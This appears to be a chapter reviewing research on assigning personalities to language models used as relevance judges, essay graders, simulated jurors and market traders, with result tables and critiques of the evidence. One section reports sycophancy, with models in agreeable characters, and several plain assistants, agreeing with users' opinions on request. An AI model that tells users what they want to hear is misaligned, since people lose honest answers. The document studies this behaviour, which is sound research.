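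To give a judge a trait, developers put a description of the trait in front of the judge's instructions. Chen and colleagues had a language model list keywords for each trait, then turn them into an instruction to imitate a person who has it. The description of low agreeableness tells the judge to speak frankly, question other people's motives and point out flaws. The one for high neuroticism says the judge often feels anxious and should voice its fears and doubts. None of the ten descriptions mentions grading, so the judge has to carry the trait over to a new task. Two mention confidence. The extravert speaks "with enthusiasm and confidence", and the character low in neuroticism should "convey confidence".

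The judge then graded passages by their relevance to a search query. A separate prompt repeated the description, showed the judge its grade and asked how confident it was. The more than 15,000 passages came from three collections that people had already graded. The judges were five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 in two sizes and DeepSeek-V3. Three of them graded everything twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that split the problem into steps. Those eight combinations of model and prompt, each run on three collections, give 24 comparisons with the no-persona baseline for each trait.

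The plain prompt opens by telling the model that it is an expert in evaluating relevance. The trait description came immediately before this line, so a judge described as messy and forgetful was then told it was an expert. The baseline judge was also told it was an expert, so these experiments measure the effect of adding a trait to an expert role.

### Strict judges and disagreeable ones

Chen and colleagues measure agreement with the human grades mainly by Cohen's kappa:

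$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of passages on which the judge and the human give the same grade, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Low agreeableness raised kappa in all 24 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.048. For GPT-4o on one collection, kappa rose from 0.364 to 0.391. The gains were small, but no other trait had as consistent an effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes models approve too readily and inflate grades, and that playing a disagreeable character makes them grade more strictly. If that is right, the shift is role-personality mimicry, since people expect a disagreeable person to be hard to please.

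Kappa can't confirm this, because it measures how closely the grades agree with human ones, not whether they went down. Some of the gain in kappa also came from having any description at all. When DeepSeek used the stepwise prompt on one collection, all ten descriptions raised kappa, both the high and the low version of every trait. With the same prompt, high and low agreeableness both raised the smaller Llama model's kappa on all three collections. The results for GPT-4o and the larger Llama are easier to read as mimicry, because high agreeableness lowered kappa every time and low agreeableness raised it.

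*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested strictness directly. Six models graded 600 Korean school essays and 700 summaries of news articles on a scale of 1 to 5, either with no role or as a strict judge. The study also tested panels of two judges, which read each other's grades and reasons and could revise their own over four rounds. The panel's final grade was the average of the two judges' grades.

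| Who grades | Essays: average grade | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: average grade | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| One judge, no role | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Strict and lenient panel | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
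| Panel with no roles | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human grade, and the rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the items matches the human ordering. The strict role lowered essay grades by more than half a grade on average but hardly changed the order of the essays. A strict judge would therefore fail more students but distinguish good essays from bad ones about as well.

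Strictness made the essay judges less accurate, but disagreeableness made the search judges more accurate. The judges' starting points may explain the difference. Without a role, the essay judges already graded slightly more harshly than people. If the search judges were too generous, as Chen and colleagues believe, harsher grading would have brought them closer to the human grades. A developer who wants to use a critical persona should therefore check whether the judge is too harsh or too generous without one.

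Song and colleagues report that when a strict and a lenient judge graded as a panel, their grades fell well below the midpoint between the grades each gave alone, so the two roles didn't cancel out. When the judges could share only their reasons and not their grades, the average essay grade was even lower, at 2.77. Two judges without roles stayed close to the single judge's grades, so discussion itself accounts for little of the drop. The problem remained when different models played the two roles. With Qwen3.5 9B as the strict judge and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, the error on essays was 1.14, against 0.53 for that Gemma model alone.

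The strict role changed grades in the way the stereotype of a strict grader predicts. This is weak evidence about personality, because the role states the grading attitude and the model doesn't have to infer it from a personality trait. The strict role also changed the summary grades less than the essay grades, possibly because the baseline prompt for summaries already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator".

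### Agreeing with the user

Agreeableness should matter most when someone wants the model to agree. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether playing agreeable characters makes models more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated each character's agreeableness by filling in a 40-item personality questionnaire. It then answered, in character, 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. A program searched for key phrases and scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

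In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The correlation across characters was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.80 in Granite 3.3 2B, but only 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B. Shah and colleagues also split the characters into a more and a less agreeable half and divided the difference between the halves by the spread within them, a measure called Cohen's *d*. It ranged from 0.46 to 1.28 in the nine models, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. (Their introduction gives a maximum of 2.33 for SmolLM3 3B, but their table of results gives that model 0.46.)

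The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was negative in three models, at −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, −0.29 in Yi 6B and −0.20 in Gemma 3 1B. Gemma and Yi may have failed to tell the characters apart, since they gave nearly all of them similar agreeableness scores. GPT-OSS did tell them apart, and its agreeable characters were still slightly less sycophantic, by roughly 2 points out of 100. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything regardless of its character, so it could not show an effect.

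A large *d* can correspond to a small difference in points when the scores hardly vary. Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy score of only 5 out of 100 when playing the average character, and the spread of its scores implies a gap of about 8 points between the agreeable and disagreeable halves of the characters. Without a character, it scored 36. Playing a character therefore reduced its sycophancy by far more than playing an agreeable one increased it. The same happened, to a lesser degree, in all nine models with a positive correlation. These models were more sycophantic as plain assistants than as the average character, so comparing only the characters would have given the misleading impression that agreeable characters make them sycophantic.

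In those nine models, the direction of the effect matches both the stereotype and psychologists' reports that agreeable people avoid conflict and give up their own position to keep the peace. No people took the test, so we don't know whether the size of the effect is realistic. The messages also asked for opinions on ethics, politics and personal choices, where agreeing isn't necessarily an error. The experiment shows that some characters are more compliant, which is a weaker finding than the claim in the paper's title.

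### Anxious and outgoing judges

Chen and colleagues chose the Big Five partly because psychologists have linked two of the traits to confidence. People high in extraversion tend to be overconfident, and people high in neuroticism tend to underestimate themselves. To test this in models, they used three measures devised by Tetsuya Sakai, one of the study's authors. Let *I⁺* be the set of right grades, *I⁻* the set of wrong ones, and *p(i)* the confidence in grade *i*, from 0 to 1:

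$$R_O = 1 - \frac{1}{|I^-|}\sum_{i \in I^-} p(i) \qquad R_U = 1 - \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i \in I^+} \bigl(1 - p(i)\bigr) \qquad \mathrm{HMR} = \frac{2 R_O R_U}{R_O + R_U}$$

*R_O* is higher when a judge is less confident in its wrong grades, and *R_U* is higher when it is more confident in its right ones. If a judge has no wrong grades, *R_O* is 1, and if it has no right ones, *R_U* is 1. HMR is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high, and it is 0 when both are 0. Suppose a judge grades three passages correctly, with confidences of 90, 60 and 40 percent, and two incorrectly, with confidences of 85 and 30 percent. Its average confidence is about 63 percent when right and 57.5 percent when wrong, so *R_U* is about 0.63, *R_O* is 1 − 0.575 = 0.425, and HMR is about 0.51.

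These formulas separate the two kinds of error that matter to someone relying on a judge, but HMR is a poor guide to calibration. A judge that always reports 50 percent confidence, regardless of the passage, has an *R_O* and an *R_U* of 0.5, and therefore an HMR of 0.5. Very few results in the study are better than that. A perfectly calibrated judge that reports 80 percent confidence in every grade has an HMR of only 0.32. Most of these judges started out far too confident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence raised their HMR.

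It is more informative to turn *R_O* and *R_U* back into average confidence. The table does this for one collection with the plain prompt.

| Model | Wrong grades: anxious | Wrong grades: baseline | Wrong grades: calm | Right grades: anxious | Right grades: baseline | Right grades: calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 89% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 77% | 76% | 89% | 95% | 93% |
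| Llama 3 70B | 64% | 73% | 82% | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 54% | 56% | 24% | 30% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 86% | 87% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

"Anxious" means high neuroticism and "calm" low neuroticism. GPT-4o and the larger Llama come close to the ideal result for mimicry, with the anxious and calm judges on opposite sides of the baseline. The anxious description also lowered their confidence more on wrong grades than on right ones, so it helped somewhat. GPT-4o mini responded only to the anxious description. Chen and colleagues name DeepSeek as the exception, although the anxious description made it slightly less confident in its wrong grades with the stepwise prompt.

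The shift in the other four models matches both the stereotype and the findings about people. However, the shift is in stated confidence, and the description called for doubts. It also wasn't always useful. On another collection, the anxious GPT-4o mini was more confident in its wrong grades (56 percent) than in its right ones (38 percent), though its HMR still rose from 0.376 to 0.406.

Extraversion is a better test, because psychologists and the public both consider outgoing people overconfident, and the models were explicitly told to be confident. Both Llama models became more confident in their wrong grades, as expected of an extravert. The larger model's confidence rose by 3 to 5 points, and the smaller one's by about 7 points in one comparison and 8 in another. DeepSeek's rose by at most 2 or 3 points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 9 to 11 points in five of six comparisons. That drop doesn't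 match how extraverts behave, the stereotype of them, or the wording of the description.

Describing the judge as low in conscientiousness reduced its confidence in wrong grades in all 24 comparisons, making this the most reliable description for doing so. Chen and colleagues suggest that a careless character feels less need to defend its judgments. But carelessness could just as well have made the judge too sure, so this is hard to count as mimicry. Lower confidence also did not mean better judgment. In one comparison, the careless Llama 3 8B had an HMR of 0.494, far above its baseline of 0.364, but its agreement with people was no better than chance.

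### Traits and cognitive biases

Psychologists have also tied personality to particular errors in decision-making. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the two Llama 3 models each of the Big Five traits and then its opposite. The models took tests designed to reveal eight biases. In the anchoring test, for example, a model read that a college had admitted or rejected one applicant, then decided whether to admit another. An unbiased judge would ignore the earlier decision.

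The table shows four cases in which He and Liu cite findings about people. In each cell, the first figure is the bias without the trait and the second is the bias with it. A negative figure means the model leaned the opposite way from the usual human error.

| Bias and trait | People with the trait | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, neuroticism | More anchoring | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.04 | −0.24 → −0.23 | 0.06 → 0.84 |
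| Anchoring, conscientiousness | Less anchoring | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.01 | −0.24 → −0.20 | 0.06 → 0.37 |
| Risk aversion, extraversion | More risk-taking | 0.04 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.39 | 0.43 → 0.16 | 0.07 → 0.41 |
| Endowment effect, neuroticism | More loss aversion | 4% → 79% | 23% → 63% | 91% → 119% | 40% → 120% |

The endowment effect is valuing a thing more because you own it. Neuroticism strengthened it in all four models, which fits people reasonably well, since economists usually explain the effect by fear of losing what one has. This is the only row of the table where the models agree. Neuroticism made Llama 3 8B follow the earlier admission decision almost completely, but it barely affected the other three models. Conscientiousness also made Llama 3 8B more prone to anchoring, the reverse of the human pattern.

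The row on risk is easy to misread. He and Liu say that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B are consistent with research on people, in which extraverts take more risks, but their figure for "risk aversion" rose sharply in both models when they played extraverts. The figure measures how much a model's preference for the risky option changes when the same choice is worded as a loss instead of a gain. A model could be easily swayed by wording and still be either bold or timid, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether playing an extravert makes a model take more risks.

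Some biases were largely absent, and none of the five personality traits created them. With or without a trait, the models almost never kept spending on something that was failing just because they had already spent money on it. Gender also made little difference to how they rated students' mathematics.

According to He and Liu, reversing a trait often did not reverse its effect. Openness and its reverse both increased anchoring in GPT-4o by about 5 or 6 points, which suggests that the model was responding to the presence of a personality description rather than its content. Agreeableness came closer to the expected pattern, raising anchoring in GPT-4o from 0.11 to 0.34, while its reverse lowered it to 0.06. Some of the figures for reversed traits are impossible, so those results call for caution. Reversed extraversion, for instance, is reported to have reduced GPT-4o's endowment effect by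 161 points from a starting value of 4.

### Good and evil characters

A villain is easier to play than an introvert because it is clearer what a villain would decide. In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, a Chinese model from Baidu, characters built from four good traits, such as integrity and altruism, or four evil ones, such as mercilessness and hypocrisy. Each trait was high in half of the 208 runs and low in the other half. The models and 370 people then judged moral dilemmas. The researchers used the answers to calculate how sensitive each judge was to moral norms and to consequences for the greater good, and how strongly it favoured utilitarian choices, which accept harm to some people for a larger benefit to others.

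| | People | GPT-4, good traits | GPT-4, evil traits | ERNIE, good traits | ERNIE, evil traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to norms | 0.31 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity to consequences | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Utilitarian tendency | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With the good traits, GPT-4 judged much like the average person. With the evil traits, its judgments became far more utilitarian. It gave no more weight to consequences for the greater good, so the change came from its turn against moral norms, which fits how most people picture a villain.

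The pattern in GPT-4 also resembles the one in real people, but is stronger. Among the 370 people, those who were more merciless were somewhat less sensitive to norms, with a correlation of −0.24. In GPT-4, the correlation between assigned mercilessness and sensitivity to norms was −0.61. The correlations between integrity and sensitivity to norms were 0.19 in people and 0.63 in GPT-4. Part of this gap comes from the design. The model received only high or low levels of each trait, whereas few of the participants were close to merciless, and a wider range of characters produces stronger correlations. Still, anyone who used GPT-4 to predict the judgments of unpleasant people in dilemmas would probably overestimate the influence of their unpleasantness.

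ERNIE gave its usual verdicts with either set of traits, even though its answers to a personality questionnaire reflected the character it was told to play. On a scale up to 5, it rated itself 4.94 for mercilessness when that trait was set high and 1.86 when it was given no character. Tests that check a persona only by questionnaire are common, and they would have counted ERNIE as a success.

The questionnaire also shows that it is hard to assign a model the absence of a bad trait. GPT-4 rated its mercilessness at 1.03 without an assigned character, but at 2.99 when the prompt said that its mercilessness was low, so merely mentioning the trait moved the model towards it. A "low" character is therefore not always the opposite of a "high" one, which may partly explain why reversed traits so often have less effect than expected.

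### Simulated jurors

Lawyers want to know how a jury will react to evidence, and some companies already sell simulations of this. *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) compared three models with about 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service. Each participant read one of four versions of a robbery confession by a man named George, which varied in how clearly they pointed to his co-defendant, William. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession increased the likelihood that William was guilty. Each model received every participant's profile and gave a rating in that person's place. These profiles covered sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, but not personality traits.

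GPT-4.1 missed the real person's rating by 2.5 points on average, Gemini 2.5 by 2.9 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.4. The participants' ratings differed from the group average by 2.0 points. Ignoring the profiles and guessing the average rating for everyone would therefore have been more accurate than any of the three models.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of juror. Claude's ratings were too low by 2.2 points for Democrats and 2.4 for both Republicans and independents. Gemini's were too high for all three groups, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. GPT-4.1 was about right on average in each group, though it made large errors on individuals.

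Harrington and Stillwell nevertheless argue that the models treated identity as a script, mainly because some groups received identical ratings. When the confession named William, GPT-4.1 gave a 9 to all 46 Black jurors, all 33 jurors whose education ended with a high school diploma, and all 64 who earned between $50,000 and $74,999. But a model that followed stereotypes would presumably rate these groups differently. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave nearly everyone a 9 because the evidence was strong, and the juror's identity had little effect. Harrington and Stillwell reach a similar conclusion about Claude, which sometimes cited a juror's higher education to justify a low rating but gave equally low ratings to jurors with less education.

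Stereotypes did appear in the model's explanations. In informal tests before the main study, the model was more likely to raise discrimination when playing a Latina nurse, and it often stressed law and order when playing a white veteran. The ratings in the main study hardly depended on which juror the model played, but a lawyer who read those explanations would think it had captured how different jurors reason.

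### Combining several characters

If characters change a judge's grades and confidence in different ways, their disagreements may contain information that no single character provides. Chen and colleagues tested this on a fourth collection of 4,304 passages. They trained a random forest to predict each passage's human grade from 22 numbers, the grade and confidence figure from each of the eleven conditions. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built on a different sample of the data. The researchers trained it on a tenth of the passages, had it predict the grades of the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different samples.

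With the plain prompt, the kappa scores were as follows.

| Model | Best single condition | All conditions, grades only | All conditions, grades and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 | 0.363 | 0.376 |

For GPT-4o mini, most of the gain came from the confidence figures. Even badly calibrated figures help, because the forest learns how they relate to accuracy. If a model is usually more confident when it is wrong, as Llama 3 8B was, the forest can learn to treat high confidence as a sign of error. Other learning methods did less well, and two of them mostly did worse than the best single condition, except with Llama.

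The comparison gives the combination an advantage, however, because the forest was trained on about 430 human grades and the single judge was given none. A forest trained on the grades and confidence of the plain judge alone, or on eleven neutral rewordings of the same prompt, might have corrected some of the same errors. Without those controls, the results support collecting several judgments and checking them against human grades, but they don't show that the judgments have to come from different personalities.

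## Investor personalities in herding experiments

Chen and colleagues had to treat human graders' opinions as the truth, because there is no other record of how relevant a document is. Market experiments can offer a firmer standard. The experimenters decide what an asset can be worth and how reliable each trader's information is, so they can calculate the best decision and see whether playing a character leads a model to depart from it. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave investor characters to four models in an experiment of this kind, which tests for herding in the economists' sense.

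### One asset and eight traders

The economists Cipriani and Guarino published the original experiment in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset in groups of eight. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and the traders don't learn which until the end. Each trader gets a private signal, either white, which suggests 100, or blue, which suggests 0, and the signal is correct 70 percent of the time. In each of eight rounds, a computer picks one trader, who buys one unit, sells one or does nothing. The others see the trade but not the signal behind it. A computerized market maker then sets a new price, equal to the expected value of the asset given all the trades so far.

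In every round, each trader states in advance what to do on a white signal and what to do on a blue one. The two answers together show whether the signal makes any difference:

- A rational decision follows the signal, buying on white and selling on blue.
- A partly rational decision follows one signal and does nothing on the other.
- A cascade is the same action on both signals. Traders who buy on both are herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and are contrarians if most were sales. The reverse holds for selling.
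- An error reverses the signals, selling on white and buying on blue.

"Rational" here only means using one's own information, which is not always the most profitable choice. In the version with fast-moving prices, however, following one's own signal is always best. The market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal.

In the version with slow-moving prices, the asset's value stays at 50 unless news arrives, which has a 15 percent probability. The market maker doesn't know whether news has arrived, so it assumes most trades are random and barely moves the price. A trader who receives a signal knows that news has arrived. After a run of purchases, buying can therefore be profitable even on a blue signal. Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price always stays at 50.

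### One decision worked through

Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revised version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, print a decision by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the slow-price version. The six earlier rounds had brought four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, and the price stood at 61.77. The model worked out the asset's expected value from its signal alone:

$$E(v \mid \text{white}) = 0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0 = 70 \qquad E(v \mid \text{blue}) = 0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 0 = 30$$

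The model chose to buy on white and sell on blue because 70 is above the price and 30 is below it, and this counts as a rational decision.

The calculation leaves out the earlier trades. Almost all of them came from traders with signals of their own (the other 5 percent act at random), so a purchase is about 2.26 times as likely if the asset is worth 100 as if it is worth nothing. Three more purchases than sales put the odds at 2.26³, or about 11.5 to 1, in favor of 100. A white signal multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, and a blue one by 0.3/0.7:

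$$E(v \mid \text{white, trades}) = 100 \times \frac{26.9}{27.9} \approx 96 \qquad E(v \mid \text{blue, trades}) = 100 \times \frac{4.9}{5.9} \approx 83$$

Both values are above the price, so the model should have bought regardless of its signal. The price was only 61.77 because the market maker thought each trade had a 14 percent chance of coming from an informed trader. The model predicted a gain of about 32 from selling on a blue signal, but on average it would have lost about 21.

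In the fast-price version, the same shortcut makes models contrarian. At a price of 15.52, a model reasoned that the asset was worth 30 even with a blue signal, and bought. But the price had fallen because others had sold on their own bad signals, and given those signals, the asset was worth about 7.

### Decisions without an assigned character

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The table compares these averages with the decisions of Cipriani and Guarino's professionals.

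| Decision | Fast prices: people | Fast prices: models | Slow prices: people | Slow prices: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Partly rational | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Buying or selling on both signals | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Doing nothing on both signals | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Error | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee put human cascade trading at around 20 percent, compared with 0 to 9 percent for the models, but the human figure for slow prices is only 12 percent. The models' average for fast prices also combines very different results. Llama 3 made rational decisions 98 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 71 percent, Nova Pro 38 percent and Claude 3.5 37 percent.

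The models never herded in these runs, because all of their cascades were contrarian. In the revised version, Hansen and Lee estimate by simulation that herding also made up only about 5 percent of human decisions with fast prices and 6 percent with slow ones. Herding would have been profitable in about 40 percent of the slow-price decisions, but people did it in only 4 percent. A model that behaved more like these professionals would therefore mainly stay out of the market more often than the baseline, and would follow the crowd only slightly more.

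*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' strategies varied less than people's, in a different market experiment known for producing bubbles among human traders. The models didn't reliably produce large bubbles. Results like these give researchers a reason to try personas, which they hope will make simulated traders less uniform and more human.

### The trader driven by greed and fear

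Hansen and Lee added one of four short profiles to the system prompt. The "human" tries to maximize its payoff, but it has bounded rationality and its decisions are "partly driven by greed and fear". The professional trader knows financial markets well and maximizes profits for its firm. The robo-advisor follows predefined rules, and the rational agent behaves like *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person described in economics textbooks. These last two agents use all available information to maximize payoff.

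Hansen and Lee based a fifth set of profiles on the original participants. They drew each profile's age, gender, occupation, length of service and degree at random from the distributions that Cipriani and Guarino had published, and ruled out unlikely combinations such as a 20-year-old manager with a doctorate. They then prompted the model to respond with the knowledge and expected behavior of a person with that profile.

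| Profile | Fast prices: rational | Fast prices: cascade trading | Slow prices: rational | Slow prices: cascade trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 9% | 97% | 0% |
| Human with greed and fear | 90% | 3% | 94% | 0% |
| Professional trader | 67% | 2% | 97% | 0% |
| Robo-advisor | 54% | 6% | 98% | 0% |
| Rational agent | 59% | 8% | 94% | 1% |
| Like the original participants | 59% | 9% | 97% | 0% |

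Hansen and Lee call the results "strikingly similar" across profiles. That is fair for the slow-price version, where the rational share stayed between 94 and 98 percent, and for four of the five profiles in the fast-price version. In the fast-price version, changes that ought not to matter, such as adjusting the randomness of the models' word choice or making the experimental currency worthless, produced rational shares from 49 to 66 percent, and the shares for those four profiles fall within that range or just above it.

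Under the greed-and-fear profile, 90 percent of decisions were rational. This is far above the baseline, so the profile probably had an effect, but in the wrong direction. The trader made many more rational decisions than a robo-advisor, although one with bounded rationality, greed and fear would be expected to make fewer. By the standard set out at the start, this counts against role-personality mimicry. In the slow-price version, the same profile fell 3 points below the baseline, but so did the perfectly rational agent's profile.

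Playing an emotional human may have led the models to make more rational decisions because they calculated less and simply treated white signals as good and blue ones as bad. With the profile, partly rational decisions fell from 29 to 8 percent, and contrarian ones from 9 to 3 percent. Both kinds of mistake often result from calculating the asset's value from the signal alone. For example, when the price was 30, all the Claude 3.5 traders in one session declined to trade on a blue signal because they valued the asset at 30 as well.

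Llama 3 already behaved this way without a profile. Only 14 percent of its explanations in the fast-price version used the signal-only calculation, compared with 63 percent for all four models together. When Claude 3.7 rated the explanations from 0 (purely logical) to 100 (purely emotional), Llama's averaged 15 in that version and the whole group's averaged 6. Yet Llama had the highest share of rational decisions, so more emotional wording doesn't have to come with worse decisions. Hansen and Lee report the profile results only as averages over the four models, so it is unknown whether the profile pushed the other models towards Llama's pattern.

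They also read the models' explanations under each profile and report that the models did not take their profiles into account. This fits the small differences but is weak evidence on its own. In the revised version, they caution that a model's stated reasoning may not be the reasoning behind its decision. A profile could change a decision without appearing in the explanation, as may have happened with the trader with greed and fear.

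The profiles based on real participants also failed to make the models act like those participants. In fast-price decisions, the professionals had bought or sold on both signals 19 percent of the time and done nothing on both 12 percent of the time. Models given matching ages, jobs and degrees did so 9 percent and 0 percent of the time, the same rates as without a profile. A job title and a degree are evidently not enough for a model to reproduce how often such a person stays out of the market.

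### When red means good news

Another of Hansen and Lee's tests shows that wording could change the models' decisions even when the arithmetic stayed the same. They replaced white and blue with green and red, first with green as the good signal and then with red. The instructions stated the probabilities in both versions, so a trader who followed them would act the same in each. The table gives the share of rational decisions with green as good news, then with red as good news.

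| Model | Fast prices | Slow prices | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 46% → 63% | 100% → 100% | 99% → 93% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 | 100% → 17% | 100% → 3% | 100% → 0% |
| Nova Pro | 38% → 1% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

When red meant good news, every decision by Claude 3.5 was an error. In all three versions, it sold on the good signal and bought on the bad one. If it had only swapped the two colors and kept calculating, it would have stayed out of some trades, as it did with the usual colors. The association of green with buying seems to have replaced the arithmetic.

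Llama 3 made a different mistake by often buying on green as well as red, even though it identified red as the good signal. In the slow-price version, it bought or sold on both signals half the time, and about 36 percent of its decisions counted as herding. One of its explanations mentioned the rising price and the earlier purchases. But a trader who would buy on either color counts as herding whenever the others have been buying, so the herding rate may overstate how much Llama followed the crowd.

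Hansen and Lee write that Nova Pro mainly remained rational under both color schemes, but their figures support this only for slow prices. Only Claude 3.7 was mostly unaffected by the change. It was the newest of the four models and the only one set to reason at length before answering, so either difference could explain this.

Words that should not have mattered thus influenced the models, but the profiles hardly did. The models could not decide without interpreting the colors, which named the evidence. The profiles were background, and the models had to work out for themselves how greed or fear would change a purchase at 61.77.

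### Personalities that changed investments

Borman, Pizzato and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?*, found much clearer effects. They gave GPT-4 a low, medium or high level of each of the Big Five traits, creating 243 simulated investors. Each investor had $1,000 to put into one of five companies and could first research each company up to five times, alone or by talking to an expert.

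| Company | Return | Chance of losing the money | Average value of $1,000 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5% | 10% | $945 |
| Platinum | 35% | 30% | $945 |
| Emerald | 89% | 50% | $945 |
| Ruby (eco-conscious) | 25% | 30% | $875 |
| Sapphire (new technology) | 80% | 60% | $720 |

The averages in the last column assume that a failed investment loses everything. The first three companies are then equally good on average and differ only in risk, so arithmetic can't choose between them. (All five lose money on average, but the investor had to pick one.)

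Borman and colleagues compared the direction of each trait's effect with earlier research on people. All five traits matched that research on both appetite for risk and the choice between researching alone and asking an expert. Open and extraverted investors more often chose one of the riskier companies, Emerald or Sapphire, while conscientious, agreeable and neurotic ones chose the safer companies.

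Neuroticism was the only trait that did not affect impulsiveness as expected. Research on people led Borman and colleagues to expect neurotic investors to take longer over a decision, but most of those played by GPT-4 looked at companies fewer than 5 times out of a possible 25. Extraversion also had the opposite of the expected effect on interest in the environmentally friendly company. The same characters matched expectations less well on a questionnaire, where only three of the five traits had the expected effect on appetite for risk. Borman and colleagues take the weaker questionnaire results as a sign that GPT-4 had learned how traits relate to behavior and was not just recalling published survey answers.

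The evidence that personality changed the investments is stronger than the evidence that it did so realistically. No people took the investment test, so the effects can be compared with human behavior only in direction, not size. There was also no investor without an assigned personality for comparison. The research stage gave investors no information about the companies, only a count of how often they had looked. Since they could learn nothing by looking again, the number of looks measures GPT-4's prediction of what such a person would do, not how that person handles evidence.

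### Loss aversion worked, herding mostly didn't

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* tested four dispositions in simulated traders, including a disposition to herd. Its 32 traders covered every combination of these dispositions and two starting styles: technical trading, which uses prices and volumes, and fundamental trading, which uses company accounts. The traders traded five American stocks at real prices through 2024 and decided every ten trading days whether to change style.

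For each disposition, the study scored how closely a trader's changes of style fitted the theory, then compared the 16 traders who had the disposition with the 16 who didn't. The table gives the chance that a trader with the disposition outscored one without it. Fifty percent means no effect, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Disposition | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 72B |
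|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84%* | 79%* | 76%* | 79%* |
| Herding | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68%* |
| Envy of the other style's profits | 68%* | 59% | 51% | 51% |
| Sensitivity to mispriced shares | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% |

Only loss aversion had a consistent effect. The other two significant results, for herding in Qwen and envy in GPT-4o mini, each had a p-value of 0.04. Both may be due to chance, since twelve tests would produce about 0.6 significant results on average even if there were no real effects.

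The wording of the descriptions helps explain why loss aversion stands out. The loss-averse trader is told to "postpone major switches and decisions" after losses, and staying with a style after a bad period raises the score. The herding trader is told to value consensus and give less weight to private information, but its description doesn't mention changing style. A prompt then sets the goal of maximizing profit and reports how much the other style has earned. A trader that follows this prompt will change style to earn more, whatever the majority is doing.

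The comparison traders were not neutral either. Those compared with the loss-averse traders were told to "cut losers decisively" and ignore the price they paid, so some of the difference could come from their switching styles more readily rather than from loss-averse traders holding on. The score also rises with the size of the fall in returns that a trader sits through, and the assigned personality guides daily trades as well. A loss-averse trader who keeps losing shares might therefore have larger swings in returns, and so a higher score, without being more reluctant to change style.

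The failure on mispriced shares is less informative because the score uses each share's return over the following 20 days, which the traders could not have known. As a check, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* ran the same tests on simple programmed traders with the four dispositions written in as rules, and all four effects appeared. The tests can therefore detect these dispositions when a trader acts on them.

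### A crowd that followed its leaders

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which models play roles such as value investor, momentum trader and contrarian. The instructions for a role can be as short as "You are a momentum trader who follows price trends." Lopez-Lira reports that the models followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money, and tried to make a profit only if the prompt told them to.

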